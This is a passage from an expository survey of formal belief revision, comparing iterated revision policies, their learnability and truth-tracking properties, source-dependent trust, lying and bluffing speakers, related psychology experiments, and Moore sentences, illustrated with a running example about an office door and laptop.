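Elmer's report makes it overwhelmingly likely that the first coin is heads and the second is tails, as Stalnaker says it should. If γ is infinitely small, this outcome is practically certain and the agent's beliefs also satisfy the AGM postulates. Pacuit and colleagues then change the assumption that the two better witnesses are independent. If these witnesses tend to be right or wrong together, perhaps because they used the same method, both coins are most likely heads. The answer C2 requires is therefore reasonable for some witnesses.

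This defends AGM better than it defends C2. Once the states include the reports, the messages are "the witnesses said tails" and "Elmer said heads". Both are true, so they don't contradict each other and C2 doesn't apply. The model gives the right answer because the modeler specified how reliable the witnesses are, which is the kind of information Stalnaker thinks a theory needs. Pacuit and colleagues concede that their agent never changes her policy or her initial probabilities and only conditions on further reports, so a critic could say that this is not a theory of changing beliefs.

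Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern studied a condition under which it is safe to leave the reports out, because the simple model and the detailed one give the same answer. The agent must be equally likely to receive a given message in every state where the message is true. The coin example does not meet this condition, because the witnesses are more likely to send an only partly wrong message in some states than in others.

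### Which rankings an agent can reach

Liberatore approaches the choice of policy from another direction. Postulates restrict what happens in a single revision or in two, but an agent may also need to be able to reach a certain ranking eventually, by some sequence of messages. He defines nine such abilities. A policy is:

- **learnable** if an agent who starts with all states tied can reach every ranking;
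- **correcting** if she can reverse the order of any two states;
- **damascan** if she can reverse her whole ranking;
- **equating** if she can make any two states tie;
- **believer** if she can make any set of states exactly the most plausible ones;
- **dogmatic** if she can do this with all the remaining states tied below them;
- **amnesic** if she can make all states tie;
- **plastic** if she can get from any ranking to any other, except the one in which all states tie;
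- **fully plastic** if she can get from any ranking to any other without exception.

Besides the policies discussed so far, Liberatore examines seven that can merge levels of a ranking. In full meet revision, the most plausible states where the message is true go to the top and all others tie. Very radical revision moves all the states where the message is true to the top, in their old order, and ties the rest. Liberatore's radical revision (not the same as radical upgrade) works like very radical revision, except that the least plausible states count as impossible and stay at the bottom even if the message is true in them.

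The other four are forms of severe revision. The basic form lifts the same states as conservative upgrade, but makes the states they overtake equally plausible. Plain severe revision also merges the next level down. Moderate and deep severe revision lift all the states where the message is true.

| Policy | Abilities | Missing abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative upgrade, restrained revision, radical upgrade | learnable, correcting, damascan | equating, believer, dogmatic, amnesic, plastic, fully plastic |
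| Very radical, severe, moderate severe and deep severe revision | all except the two missing ones | amnesic, fully plastic |
| Full meet and plain severe revision | correcting, equating, believer, dogmatic | learnable, damascan, amnesic, plastic, fully plastic |
| Liberatore's radical revision | correcting, equating, believer, dogmatic, amnesic | learnable, damascan, plastic, fully plastic |

The proof that the first three policies are learnable builds a ranking from the bottom up. Suppose Alice starts with all four states tied and hears, in turn, "the laptop is gone", "the door was open and the laptop is inside" and "the door was closed and the laptop is inside". Each message lifts one group of tied states above everything else, so she ends up with s1 first, s2 second, and s3 and s4 tied for last, which is her original ranking. When a message is true only in states that are tied, the three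 policies give the same result, so one proof covers them all. Hearing the same three messages in the opposite order would reverse the ranking.

These policies are not equating because they can split a level but never merge two. Suppose Alice realises that she leaves her door open about half the time, and wants to treat s1 and s2 as equally plausible. No sequence of messages about the door and the laptop will make them equally plausible for her. If she hears "open" and "closed" alternately, she changes her mind each time and never becomes undecided. Garapa designed the middle level of credibility for this kind of doubt.

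No policy in the table is fully plastic. Liberatore shows that this holds for any policy by which the agent believes every message and ignores tautologies, because no message can leave all states tied unless they were tied already. If a message did leave all states tied, they would all be most plausible. Since the agent believes the message, it would be true in all of them, which makes it a tautology. The agent would have ignored it, so the states must have been tied before.

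Conservative upgrade, restrained revision and radical upgrade have exactly the same abilities, so this test shows what all three lack but cannot help Alice choose among them. Liberatore adds that an ability may be of little use if an agent needs an implausible series of messages to use it. With severe revision, for example, Alice may have to erase nearly all of her ranking and rebuild it level by level, even when the ranking she wants is close to the one she has.

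### Belief algebras

Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, want postulates that allow only one outcome. They have in mind applications such as traffic control, where several software agents start with the same beliefs, receive the same information and have to stay in agreement. If each agent may choose any policy that satisfies Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, their beliefs can diverge.

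A belief algebra compares sets of states instead of single states. For sets U and V with no states in common, U ≫ V means that the agent finds it more believable that the actual state is in U than in V. A ranking of states gives such an algebra if we define U ≫ V to hold whenever some state in U is more plausible than every state in V. But an algebra can leave some sets uncompared. A message φ then amounts to one comparison, which puts the set of states where φ is true above the set where it is false, along with whatever follows from that comparison. It does not by itself put each state where φ is true above each state where φ is false.

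Meng and colleagues propose six postulates for revising one algebra by another:

1. The result contains every comparison in the message.
2. It follows from comparisons in the old beliefs and the message, with nothing added.
3. If the old beliefs and the message are both complete rankings, so is the result.
4. In that case, states that tie in the message keep their old order.
5. If the old beliefs or the message contain fewer comparisons but have the same main levels, the result contains no additional comparisons.
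6. Within these limits, the agent keeps as much of her old beliefs as possible.

They prove that exactly one way of revising satisfies all six. The agent first extends her old beliefs and the message into complete rankings. She combines these by giving the message priority and using the old ranking to break ties, which is a radical upgrade if the message is a plain fact. She then keeps only the old comparisons that survive in the combined ranking, and adds the message and whatever follows.

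When Alice hears that the door was open, she puts s2 first and keeps s1 above s3. She leaves s4 uncompared with s1 and s3, because she could justify ranking it above either only by adding to what she was told. Her strict comparisons are exactly the ones shared by all four rankings that Darwiche and Pearl allow. If she then hears that the laptop is gone, she moves to s4 under this method, so she still believes that the door was open. If she instead hears the colleague's remark, she cannot choose between s1 and s4 and suspends judgment, whereas a restrained agent returns to s1 and a radical agent moves to s4.

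That seems a sensible response to the colleague's remark, since Alice's ranking gives her no reason to trust Bob more or less than her old belief about the laptop. But other methods may also be rational. The fifth postulate makes radical upgrade the limit on what an agent may conclude, and a different limit would presumably give a different, equally definite method. Meng and colleagues suggest that rational agents revise in much the same way and reach different results because their beliefs differ. Aravanis and colleagues disagree, and prove that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates allow policies that no ranking can capture, so two agents with the same ranking may respond differently to the same news. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) also treats an agent's state as more than a ranking.

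Belief algebras do not solve the circuit problem if the message is only "both work", because the agent still has no opinion about the multiplier after learning that the adder is broken. But they also allow a message to include the comparison that the multiplier is more likely to work than not even if the adder is broken, and the agent then keeps her belief about the multiplier. Whoever writes the message has to know to include this comparison.

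The method also takes a lot of computation. With four states there are 81 pairs of sets to consider, counting the empty set. Five basic facts give 32 states and almost two quadrillion pairs, so Meng and colleagues list a faster algorithm as future work.

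## Whether contradicted states should be kept or deleted

If Alice ranks her states by plausibility, she can delete the ones that a report contradicts without making her beliefs inconsistent. After Bob's first report, deletion leaves s2 ranked above s4, so she has the same beliefs about the door and the laptop as she would after a radical upgrade.

Deletion becomes a problem when Bob calls back with his correction. Neither s2 nor s4 fits it, so if she has deleted s1 and s3, she has no states left. After a radical upgrade, she still has s1 and s3 to return to.

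If at least one state fits every report Alice has heard, keeping contradicted states gives her the same beliefs about the facts as deleting them. Take a state s that fits every report and a state t that doesn't. When Alice hears the last report that is false in t, she ranks s above t. Any later reports are true in both, so s stays above t. The states that fit every report keep their original order among themselves, so her most plausible states are the same as if she had deleted all the others. The two methods can give her different beliefs only when the reports conflict, in which case at least one report must be false.

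### Settling on the truth

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, compare the methods by whether they lead an agent to the truth in the long run. They describe a learning situation by a set of states and a set of possible observations, each of which is true in some of the states. Both sets may be infinite but must be countable. The agent receives an endless stream of observations, one at a time. In the simplest case, every observation in the stream is true, and every true observation appears at least once.

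A method settles on the truth in the limit if, whichever state is actual and in whatever order the observations arrive, the agent eventually ranks the actual state as the single most plausible one and always does so afterward. E. Mark Gold introduced this criterion in 1967 in a study of how a learner could infer a grammar from examples. The agent may change her mind many times before then, and she need not know that she has settled on the truth.

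In some situations, no method is guaranteed to settle on the truth. Suppose a lamp may flash any finite number of times or go on flashing forever, and each observation gives only a lower bound on the number of flashes. A method that gets the finite cases right must eventually answer "exactly five" if it receives nothing beyond "at least five". The sixth flash can come just after that answer, the seventh just after the method switches to "exactly six", and so on. If this continues forever, the method never stops changing its answer.

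A situation is learnable if at least one method settles on the truth in it. A revision policy is universal if, for every learnable situation, it settles on the truth from at least one starting ranking, though not necessarily from every one.

### When every observation is true

Baltag and colleagues prove that deletion and radical upgrade are universal. Their proof uses an idea of Dana Angluin's from 1980. In a learnable situation, each state s has a "tell-tale", a finite list of observations true in s. If the whole list is also true in another state t, then some observation is true in t and false in s. Without this condition, an agent who had settled on s might never receive evidence against it, even if t were the actual state.

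The proof ranks s above every other state in which the tell-tale of s is true. Some tell-tales need extra observations so that the ranking is never circular. If s is the actual state, the agent eventually observes everything in its tell-tale. Deletion then leaves only s and states ranked below it, and no true observation can delete s, so s stays on top. Radical upgrade leads to the same beliefs when all observations are true, so it is universal too.

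Conservative upgrade, which moves only the most plausible states that fit a report to the top, is not universal. Suppose Alice knows that something went wrong at her office, so that only s2 (door open), s3 (laptop gone) and s4 (both) remain. She is told only about things that went wrong, so she can hear "open" and "gone" but never "closed" or "inside". If s2 is actual, she will hear only "open", which is also true in s4, so she can settle on s2 only if she starts with it above s4. For the same reason, s3 must start above s4. But then, if s4 is actual, each report of "open" moves s2 to the top and each report of "gone" moves s3 to the top, so she never comes to believe s4.

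Now suppose that s4 is actual and she starts with the order s2, s3, s4. Deletion removes s3 when she hears "open" and s2 when she hears "gone", which leaves s4. Radical upgrades produce the order s2, s4, s3 and then s4, s3, s2. After conservative upgrades, her most plausible state is s2 whenever she has just heard "open" and s3 whenever she has just heard "gone", so she never believes that both things happened.

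*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that conservative upgrade does better when the agent can observe the negation of anything she can observe, and that it is universal if there are also only finitely many states. The agent should start with all states equally plausible. Each true observation then removes the states where it is false from the top group, until only the actual state is left there. This corrects a detail in the 2019 paper, which gives a four-state example to show that conservative upgrade can fail even when negations are observable. The example leaves out the negations of two of its observations, and by the new theorem no finite example could work. According to Baccini and colleagues, Gierasimczuk showed in 2010 that the policy fails in some situations with infinitely many states.

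Even in the finite case, the success of conservative upgrade depends on the agent's initial ranking. If Alice can hear "open", "closed", "inside" and "gone", deletion and radical upgrade settle on the truth from any ranking of her four states, because only one state fits both true reports. Conservative upgrade does so only if all four states start out tied. Suppose she starts with her usual ranking, s4 is actual, and she hears "open" once and "gone" ever after. The first "gone" puts s3 and s4 on top together, and the later ones leave them there. From then on she has no opinion about whether the door is open, although she was correctly told that it is.

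Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, measured the difference in computer simulations. Each series had 200 randomly generated tests, with about five states, about twelve possible observations, a random starting ranking and only true data. Deletion found the actual state in 94 to 98 percent of the tests, radical upgrade in 97 to 99 percent and conservative upgrade in 77 to 82 percent. Deletion and radical upgrade, the two universal policies, missed a few cases partly because some of the random situations were not learnable. These small tests don't show how the gap changes as the number of states grows into the hundreds.

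An agent may only need to answer a question about the actual state, such as whether the door was open. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) extends the result for deletion to such questions. If any method can settle on the right answer to a question, deletion can too, provided it starts from a suitable ranking. But that ranking may have to distinguish between states that give the same answer.

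An example due to Konstantin Genin has the same structure as the following case. A forager wants to know whether a mushroom is edible. It belongs to species A or species B. In species A, a mushroom with a ring on its stem is poisonous and one without a ring is edible. In species B, the reverse is true. She will eventually see the species, and she will see the ring if there is one, but she can never be sure that she hasn't overlooked it. If she treats all the edible states as more plausible than all the poisonous ones, a ringless B mushroom will always seem edible to her. If she does the opposite, a ringless A mushroom will always seem poisonous, and if she treats them as equally plausible, she will never decide about either. To get the right answer in every case, she has to presume that there is no ring until she sees one, even though her question is not about rings.

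### Rankings without a most plausible state

The universality proof allows rankings that most of the literature excludes. The definition of a plausibility model given earlier, which van Benthem and Smets also use, requires every non-empty set of states to have most plausible members, but some learnable situations have no suitable ranking that meets this requirement.

Suppose Alice wonders how many keys to her office exist, and she only ever learns upper bounds, such as "there are at most 20 keys". Every true bound eventually reaches her, including the exact number. She can learn the number by always guessing the lowest bound so far. To make the same guesses by deleting contradicted states, she has to rank 21 keys as more plausible than 20, 22 as more plausible than 21, and so on without end. When she hears "at most 20", she deletes every number above 20, and 20 is the most plausible of those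 left.

Now suppose her ranking does have a most plausible state, say 12 keys, when there are really 15. Every bound she hears is 15 or higher, and all of these would also be true if there were 12. Under AGM, an agent who considers a state possible must still consider it possible after hearing something true in it, because Inclusion lets her conclude only what follows from her earlier beliefs and the report together. So she never rules out 12. Baltag and colleagues conclude that no AGM-like method is universal if every ranking must have most plausible states.

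Because the ranking is endless, Alice has no most plausible state before she hears any bound, so on the usual definition she believes everything. Baltag and colleagues therefore say that an agent believes φ if φ is true in some state and in every state at least as plausible as it. The two definitions agree whenever there are most plausible states.

Under the new definition, Alice believes that there are more than 10 keys, because this is true in the state with 11 keys and in every more plausible state. For the same reason, she believes that there are more than 1,000, more than a million, and so on. Any finite number of these beliefs can be true together, so she never believes a contradiction, and her beliefs still satisfy KD45. But no number of keys makes all of them true. Baltag and colleagues (2016) compare this to an infinite version of the lottery paradox, in which someone believes of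 each ticket that it will lose while knowing that one will win. We can no longer describe Alice's beliefs by a set of states she considers possible, because that set would be empty.

An agent can avoid this by giving up AGM instead. If Alice starts with no opinion and then always believes that the number of keys equals the lowest bound she has heard, her beliefs can always all be true together, and she settles on the truth. But when she first hears "at most 20", she concludes "exactly 20", which doesn't follow from the report and what she believed before, so she violates Inclusion. Baltag and colleagues think universality requires the endless rankings, and leave open whether it is worth accepting them.

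This drawback affects fewer cases than the theorem may suggest. In a finite model, every ranking has most plausible states. Even with infinitely many states, an ordinary ranking is enough if the agent can observe negations. She can number the states and rank them in that order, so that only finitely many come before the actual state, and each of those eventually conflicts with something she observes. If Alice could also hear "there are at least 15 keys", she could rank smaller numbers first.

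### When some observations are false

To study errors, Baltag and colleagues assume that the agent can observe negations, so that a later observation can correct an earlier one. They call a stream of observations fair if it contains every true observation and only finitely many false ones, and the negation of each false one appears later in the stream.

Suppose Alice starts with no opinions, so all four states tie, and s1 is actual. She hears "open", which is false, then "inside", and from then on only "closed".

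| Alice hears | Deletion | Conservative upgrade | Radical upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open" (false) | s2 and s4 tied | s2 and s4 tied, then s1 and s3 tied | s2 and s4 tied, then s1 and s3 tied |
| "inside" | s2 | s2, s4, then s1 and s3 tied | s2, s1, s4, s3 |
| "closed" | no states | s1 and s3 tied, then s2, s4 | s1, s3, s2, s4 |
| "closed" from then on | no states | no change | no change |

Deletion removes the actual state at the first report, and no later report can restore it. This happens whatever the starting ranking, so deletion is not universal for fair streams. Conservative upgrade gives Alice the right belief about the door, but she loses her belief about the laptop when the door report is corrected. This is because "inside" moved only s2, which was then the most plausible state with the laptop inside. Baccini and colleagues use a similar stream with two false reports to prove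 that conservative upgrade is not universal for fair streams, even with finitely many states.

Radical upgrade ends with s1 on top because a corrected error has no effect on the final ranking. Suppose an agent hears p, then any series of other reports, then "not p". If p is true in one of two states and false in the other, the final report alone determines their order. If p has the same truth value in both, the first report did not change their order, and later reports affect them as if she had never heard it. She therefore ends up with the ranking she would have had without the first report.

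In the table, "inside" and "closed" alone would also have produced the ranking s1, s3, s2, s4. Likewise, after Bob's call Alice has the ranking she would have had if he had said only that her door was closed. In a fair stream, the agent's ranking after the last correction is the same as if she had heard only the truth, so radical upgrade remains universal.

| What the agent observes | Deletion | Radical upgrade | Conservative upgrade |
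|---|---|---|---|
| Only truths, some negations unobservable | universal | universal | not universal |
| Only truths, all negations observable, finitely many states | universal | universal | universal |
| Only truths, all negations observable, infinitely many states | universal | universal | not universal |
| Finitely many errors, all later corrected | not universal | universal | not universal |

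These results are a reason to keep contradicted states whenever a report might be wrong. If every report is true, radical upgrade leads to the same beliefs as deletion, and if some are false, the agent can still recover. But when every report is true, deletion also gives the agent knowledge. Deleting states after "open" and "inside" leaves Alice with s2 alone, so she knows that s2 is the actual state. After radical upgrades, all four states remain in her ranking and she merely believes it. This may be a good reason to delete when the evidence is something like an ace lying face up on the table.

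### Speed, cost and lasting errors

The theorems put no limit on how long the agent has to wait for a true observation. One must arrive eventually, but until then the agent may be wrong about almost everything. A method that settles on the truth after a million reports counts as no worse than one that needs three.

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk studied revision when time is short. In one experiment, agents started with a budget of at most 100 units that halved at each revision, and they stopped when it fell below one, so they could revise at most seven times. Agents who picked one of their tied states at random did better than those who waited for the data to break the tie, and the gain was largest for conservative upgrade. Guessing is riskier with deletion because the agent discards the states she did not pick. If two states tie and one is actual, she is equally likely to find it early or delete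 it for good.

The theorems also don't account for storage and computation, which Baccini and colleagues explicitly set aside. Deletion makes the model smaller, while radical upgrade keeps every state. An agent can save space by storing the reports she has heard and working out the ranking from them. *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) points out that some of these histories describe a ranking very briefly while others are very long, so it is important to find reports that she can drop. The argument about corrected errors shows that, under radical upgrade, a report becomes redundant as soon as the agent hears it again or hears its negation.

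Errors that nobody later corrects are more serious. Suppose s1 is actual, and Alice hears "closed", then the false report "open", and after that only "inside". She has heard every truth and only one falsehood, but because the true report about the door came before the false one, radical upgrades leave her believing forever that the door was open. If two people contradict each other about the door forever, she never stops changing her mind.

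The agent may also introduce the errors herself. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model agents who read more into an observation than it contains, such as taking "open" to mean "open, and the laptop is gone". If s2 is the actual state, Alice then forms a false belief from a true report, and no policy will correct it if she makes the same mistake every time. With radical upgrade, she recovers if she stops misreading after finitely many reports and then receives all the true observations. Another of their agents revises only after hearing contrary evidence several times. This agent may never learn something reported only once, but can still reach the truth if every true report keeps being repeated.

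## Whether the source should decide if information is accepted

The agents described so far treat a report the same way no matter who makes it. Some judge it by its content, and others accept anything they have not ruled out. But Alice would probably respond differently to a colleague who has just walked past her door than to one who enjoys practical jokes.

Rodenhäuser's *A Matter of Trust* (2014) starts from an example by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Someone may learn that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a tabloid, from a serious newspaper, from a zoologist's article in *Nature* or by going there and seeing them. The information is the same each time, but the source affects how firmly the person believes it. Someone who has seen the tigers learns nothing from the tabloid, whereas a reader of the tabloid still learns something by seeing them.

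### Attitudes to sources

Rodenhäuser represents trust in a source as a plan for changing one's mind. A dynamic attitude is a function that takes a message and the agent's current ranking and returns a new ranking of the same states or of some of them. It must meet four requirements:

- Hearing a message twice in a row from the same source has the same effect as hearing it once.
- States that the agent has already ruled out make no difference.
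- A contradiction either changes nothing or leaves the agent with no states.
- Every attitude has an opposite, which treats φ as the original attitude treats "not φ".

For example, the requirement about repetition rules out an agent who moves the states where φ is true up one place each time she hears φ.

The three upgrade policies compared earlier now represent degrees of trust. Strong trust corresponds to radical upgrade, moderate trust to restrained revision and minimal trust to conservative upgrade. The table shows what each policy does to Alice's original ranking (s1, then s2, then s3 and s4 tied) when Bob says that the door was open.

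| Her attitude to Bob | New ranking | Belief about the door | Belief about the door if she then learns that the laptop is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible trust | s2, s4 (s1 and s3 removed) | open | open |
| Strong trust | s2, s4, s1, s3 | open | open |
| Moderate trust | s2, s1, s4, s3 | open | open |
| Minimal trust | s2, s1, then s3 and s4 tied | open | no opinion |
| Semi-trust | s1 and s2 tied, then s3 and s4 tied | no opinion | no opinion |
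| Neutrality | unchanged | closed | no opinion |
| Strong distrust | s1, s3, s2, s4 | closed | closed |

Semi-trust adds the most plausible states where the message is true to the states already ranked most plausible. Rodenhäuser compares it to the way many people treat a weather forecast. If they expected sunshine and the forecast is for rain, they stop expecting sunshine without quite expecting rain. A neutral agent ignores the source. Strong distrust is the opposite of strong trust, so Alice upgrades with "the door was closed". Her belief about the door stays the same, but finding the laptop gone would no longer make her doubt it.

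One attitude is stronger than another if, after a message from a source of the first kind, the same message from a source of the second kind changes nothing. This is the difference between seeing the tigers and reading the tabloid. Each attitude in the table, from infallible trust down to neutrality, is stronger than the next. Distrust is not on this scale because it moves the agent away from believing what the source says.

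No single policy handled both Booth and Meyer's wildlife park and Darwiche and Pearl's murder case, but varying trust by source does. Suppose the park visitor strongly trusts her own eyes but only minimally trusts the local man. After she sees that the creature is red, a red bird and a red non-bird are tied as most plausible. His remark that it is a bird if it is red makes the red bird most plausible, with the red non-bird second. When she sees that it is not a bird, she concludes that it is a red non-bird and drops his remark. If the investigator strongly trusts the evidence against both John and Mary, she concludes that both were involved. We still have to judge how far the agent should trust each source, because the stories don't specify it, but she no longer has to treat a stranger's remark like something she saw.

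### Why an agent needs sources she only half trusts

Rodenhäuser proves that an agent who trusts all her sources at least minimally cannot reach every plausibility ranking of states. Suppose only two states remain possible for her, and she finds s1 more plausible than s2. A message true in both changes nothing, and a message false in both either changes nothing or leaves her with no states. A message true in only one puts that state on top, so she can never come to find the two equally plausible.

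Liberatore's result that no policy in his table is fully plastic depends on the same obstacle, because it assumes that the agent believes every message. Semi-trust avoids this obstacle. If a semi-trusted source tells Alice that the door was open and then that the laptop is gone, the first message makes s1 and s2 equally plausible, and the second makes s3 and s4 as plausible as those two. She then has no opinion about either matter. Rodenhäuser shows that infallible trust, minimal trust and semi-trust together can produce any ranking of the states that the agent has not ruled out.

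### Trusting someone about some things

People rarely trust a source on every subject. Rodenhäuser's example is a mathematician whom we trust about mathematics but not about administration. To represent this, he combines two attitudes, so that the agent strongly trusts the mathematician on a given set of messages and ignores the rest. This is close to credibility-limited revision, except that the set of credible sentences depends on the source, so Alice can have one set for Bob and another for Carol.

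*Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) describes expertise more finely, in terms of which states a source can tell apart. Before revising, the agent works out how far she can trust the source's message, and she often accepts only part of it. Suppose Bob can see Alice's door from the corridor but not her desk. He can tell s1 and s3 from s2 and s4, but he cannot tell s2 from s4. If he says that the door was open and the laptop is gone, which is true only in s4, Alice should accept only that the state is s2 or s4. She then believes that the door was open and keeps her earlier belief about the laptop.

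What Bob could see gives her a reason to accept the part about the door, a choice that Aravanis and Koutras's method left open.

Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel's *Trust-based belief change* presents a modal logic that can express how much the receiver trusts a source as well as what she believes.

### Truthful, bluffing and lying speakers

Event models can express several of these attitudes. In the earlier model of Bob's report, ranking "Bob is right" above "Bob is wrong" amounts to strong trust, the reverse ranking to strong distrust, and a tie to neutrality. Rodenhäuser leaves open which attitudes the rule can produce in general.

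This model does not distinguish whether Bob is lying or mistaken. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three events by the speaker's own beliefs. A speaker who says φ is truthful if she believes φ, lying if she believes φ is false, and bluffing if she has no opinion. A truthful announcement can therefore be false. The speaker knows which event is taking place, but the hearer doesn't. The hearer considers truthfulness most plausible, then bluffing, then lying, which van Ditmarsch calls about as charitable as a hearer can be.

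To apply the model, we have to include Bob's opinion about the door in the states, but we can leave out the laptop. Suppose Alice initially believes that the door was closed, that Bob knows this, and that when Bob has an opinion, it is usually correct. Bob then says that the door was open. The table gives each state's place before the report, after it with van Ditmarsch's ranking of the events, and after it with that ranking reversed.

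| Door | Bob's opinion | Before | Truthful, bluffing, lying | Lying, bluffing, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| closed | none | 2 (tied) | 3 | 3 |
| open | open | 2 (tied) | 1 | 5 |
| closed | open | 3 (tied) | 2 | 6 |
| open | none | 3 (tied) | 4 | 4 |
| open | closed | 4 | 6 | 2 |

With the charitable ranking, Alice believes that the door was open and that Bob thinks so too. With the reversed ranking, she believes that the door was closed and that Bob is lying.

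Reversing the ranking makes the hearer believe that the speaker believes the opposite of what he says. Whether she comes to believe the opposite herself depends on how well informed she thinks he is. If Alice thought that Bob was guessing about her door, she would go on believing that it was closed under either ranking, and the ranking would affect only whether she thought he was honest. If she thought that he always confused her door with the one opposite, the reversed ranking would lead her to believe that her door was open, because she would think he was both mistaken and lying, which would make his statement true. If she ranked bluffing first, she would learn only that he had no opinion, which normally leaves her belief about the door unchanged.

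Strong distrust, by contrast, always leads the agent to believe the opposite of a message unless she has already ruled that opposite out. Rodenhäuser has in mind the liars in Raymond Smullyan's logic puzzles, who always say what is false. Few real people warrant this attitude. If Alice believed her door was closed and Bob, whom she strongly distrusted, told her the same, she would conclude that it was open just because he agreed with her. Someone who is merely careless with the truth gives her no reason to do this, so neutrality is a better attitude toward him.

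### Whether refusal is a kind of distrust

One theory can represent distrust, neutrality and trust, as well as the skeptical agent's refusal. In one of Rodenhäuser's combined attitudes, an agent ignores a source if she already believes the opposite of what it says, and otherwise trusts it minimally. An agent with this attitude to every source has the same beliefs about plain facts as Steiner's agent. But her existing beliefs, rather than the source, determine whether she accepts a message, so the theory can describe refusal based on content without explaining it by trust.

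Van Ditmarsch's three events explain some of these refusals. In Booth and Varzinczak's example, a five-year-old tells his aunt that he had lunch with the King. She may be sure that he is sincere and still think he imagined it. Suppose she scores the states in which he believes he had this lunch as follows, with lower numbers for more plausible states.

| What happened | Score |
|---|---|
| No royal visit to a school, and he imagined the lunch | 2 |
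| A visit and a lunch | 3 |
| A visit, but he imagined the lunch | 4 |
| A lunch without a visit | 10 |

With the charitable ranking of events, the boy's claim puts these four states at the top in this order, so she believes that he is truthful but mistaken. If she then learns that the King visited a school, the second state becomes the most plausible and she accepts that the lunch took place. She would also accept this if she had learned of the visit before hearing the boy's claim. An ordinary ranking is enough here. Booth and Varzinczak needed states with dissonant intervals because their states do not include what the boy believes.

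This also partly answers the earlier objection that the event-priority rule takes the agent's judgment of a report as given. Alice and the aunt rank the three events the same way, but only one accepts what she hears, because they started with different rankings of states.

The rule still fails for stories that nobody could sincerely believe. A listener to the Grimms' tale who ranks truthful speech first will conclude that the storyteller believes there is a cow on the roof, unless she has already ruled this out. To conclude that he is making it up, she has to rank the events differently for this story, so the content affects her trust in the speaker. A fixed attitude to the source therefore cannot entirely explain why people refuse information because of its content.

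### When trust itself has to change

Most of these theories do not explain how an agent should revise her trust. Rodenhäuser keeps attitudes fixed while messages arrive, and says this is unrealistic. Van Ditmarsch notes that his agents can detect lies but do not change their strategy afterward.

In *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025), the lack of such an account brings back the credulous agent's problem. An agent has some data and trusts a certain set of data. She believes whatever is true in every state that fits her data and in which the trusted set is trustworthy. If there is no such state, she believes everything. She then has to trust something else, but the paper leaves open how she should choose.

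One remedy is to treat trust as a belief like any other. Alice's states could also specify how reliable Bob is in general, as the witness model of Pacuit and colleagues does for particular reports. Finding out that he was wrong about her door could then make states in which he is unreliable more plausible, and so affect how she takes his next report. This would make the model much larger, and someone would have to decide how plausible each level of reliability is to begin with.

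### How people revise their beliefs

In experiments that Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier published in 1997, participants accepted a conditional, a plain fact and the conclusion that follows from them, and were then told that the conclusion was false. They gave up the conditional more readily than the fact, although giving up either would have restored consistency.

According to *Latest results* (2013), Ann Wolf, Susann Rieger and Markus Knauff (2012) gave participants inconsistent statements and varied the speaker. For example, participants read "if Chris goes to work then he will take the car", followed by the facts that Chris does not take the car and that Chris goes to work. They believed the conditional less if the speaker had an occupation that people tend to distrust, such as used-car salesman or real-estate agent, than if the speaker was a pilot or a firefighter. The sentences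 were otherwise the same, so a theory based only on their content cannot explain the difference.

Content and source also interact. Wertgen and Richter (2020) gave people short narratives containing implausible information from more or less credible sources. They collected explicit judgments and measures taken during reading, and found that the source's credibility influenced how readers checked the information.

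Other studies suggest that people look for an explanation of the contradiction. In the second experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), participants received plausible explanations written by people in the first experiment, each describing something that could stop the conditional from holding. When asked how they would revise their information, they changed more than one belief on average. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three further studies with the same pattern, whether participants were given an explanation or had to think of one.

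Both papers describe such revisions as non-minimal and see them as a departure from classical theory. These revisions do count against any theory on which a rational agent gives up as few statements as possible, but AGM does not require this. It allows Alice to change her mind about both the laptop and the door when she hears Bob's report, and to add an explanation when a report contradicts her beliefs. Someone who hears that Chris went to work without the car and concludes that it had broken down may have moved to the most plausible state that fits the report.

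The experiments can show that a theory leaves out something people rely on when they revise their beliefs. That is a reason to ask whether people are right to rely on it, but the experiments cannot settle the question, because a common way of reasoning may still be a mistake. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, whether people are right to rely on a speaker's occupation depends on how well it indicates that the statement is true. A used-car salesman who works with Chris probably knows more about Chris's journey to work than a pilot who has never met him.

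## Information about beliefs, and conversations between agents

Almost everything Bob has told Alice so far was about her office, but people also talk about each other's beliefs, in remarks such as "you are wrong about that" or "you haven't heard yet, but you got the job". By conditions 4 and 5, an agent is already aware of what she does and doesn't believe, but such remarks can still give her something to revise because, as Smets notes in the lecture slides *Learning by Questions and Answers*, they can also contain information about the world. If Alice believes that the door was closed and Bob truthfully tells her that she is wrong, she can combine his remark with what she knows about her own beliefs and conclude that the door was open.

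### True sentences that an agent cannot believe

Suppose Bob says, "Your door was open and you don't believe it." Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who pointed out how odd it is to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though this could be true. Bob's sentence can be true as well. But if o stands for "the door was open", no agent who satisfies KD45 can believe o ∧ ¬Bo:

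1. If she believed it, she would believe o, and she would also believe that she doesn't believe o.
2. By condition 4, an agent who believes o believes that she believes it.
3. She would therefore believe a contradiction, which condition D excludes.

The table shows what happens when Alice hears Bob's sentence, starting from two different sets of beliefs. In the first, she is unsure about the door but sure about the laptop, so s1 and s2 tie as most plausible. In the second, she has her original beliefs, and only s1 is most plausible. She does not believe o in either case, so Bob's sentence is true in s2 and s4. The actual state is s2.

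| Alice's belief before | After state removal | After refusing contradictions | After a radical upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about the door | open | open | open |
| Closed | inconsistent beliefs | closed | open |

If Alice was unsure, all three methods lead her to believe that the door was open. Bob's sentence then becomes false, because she now believes it. Under the rule of refusing contradictions, she has accepted the message, but she neither believes it nor keeps her old beliefs. Relative success requires one or the other.

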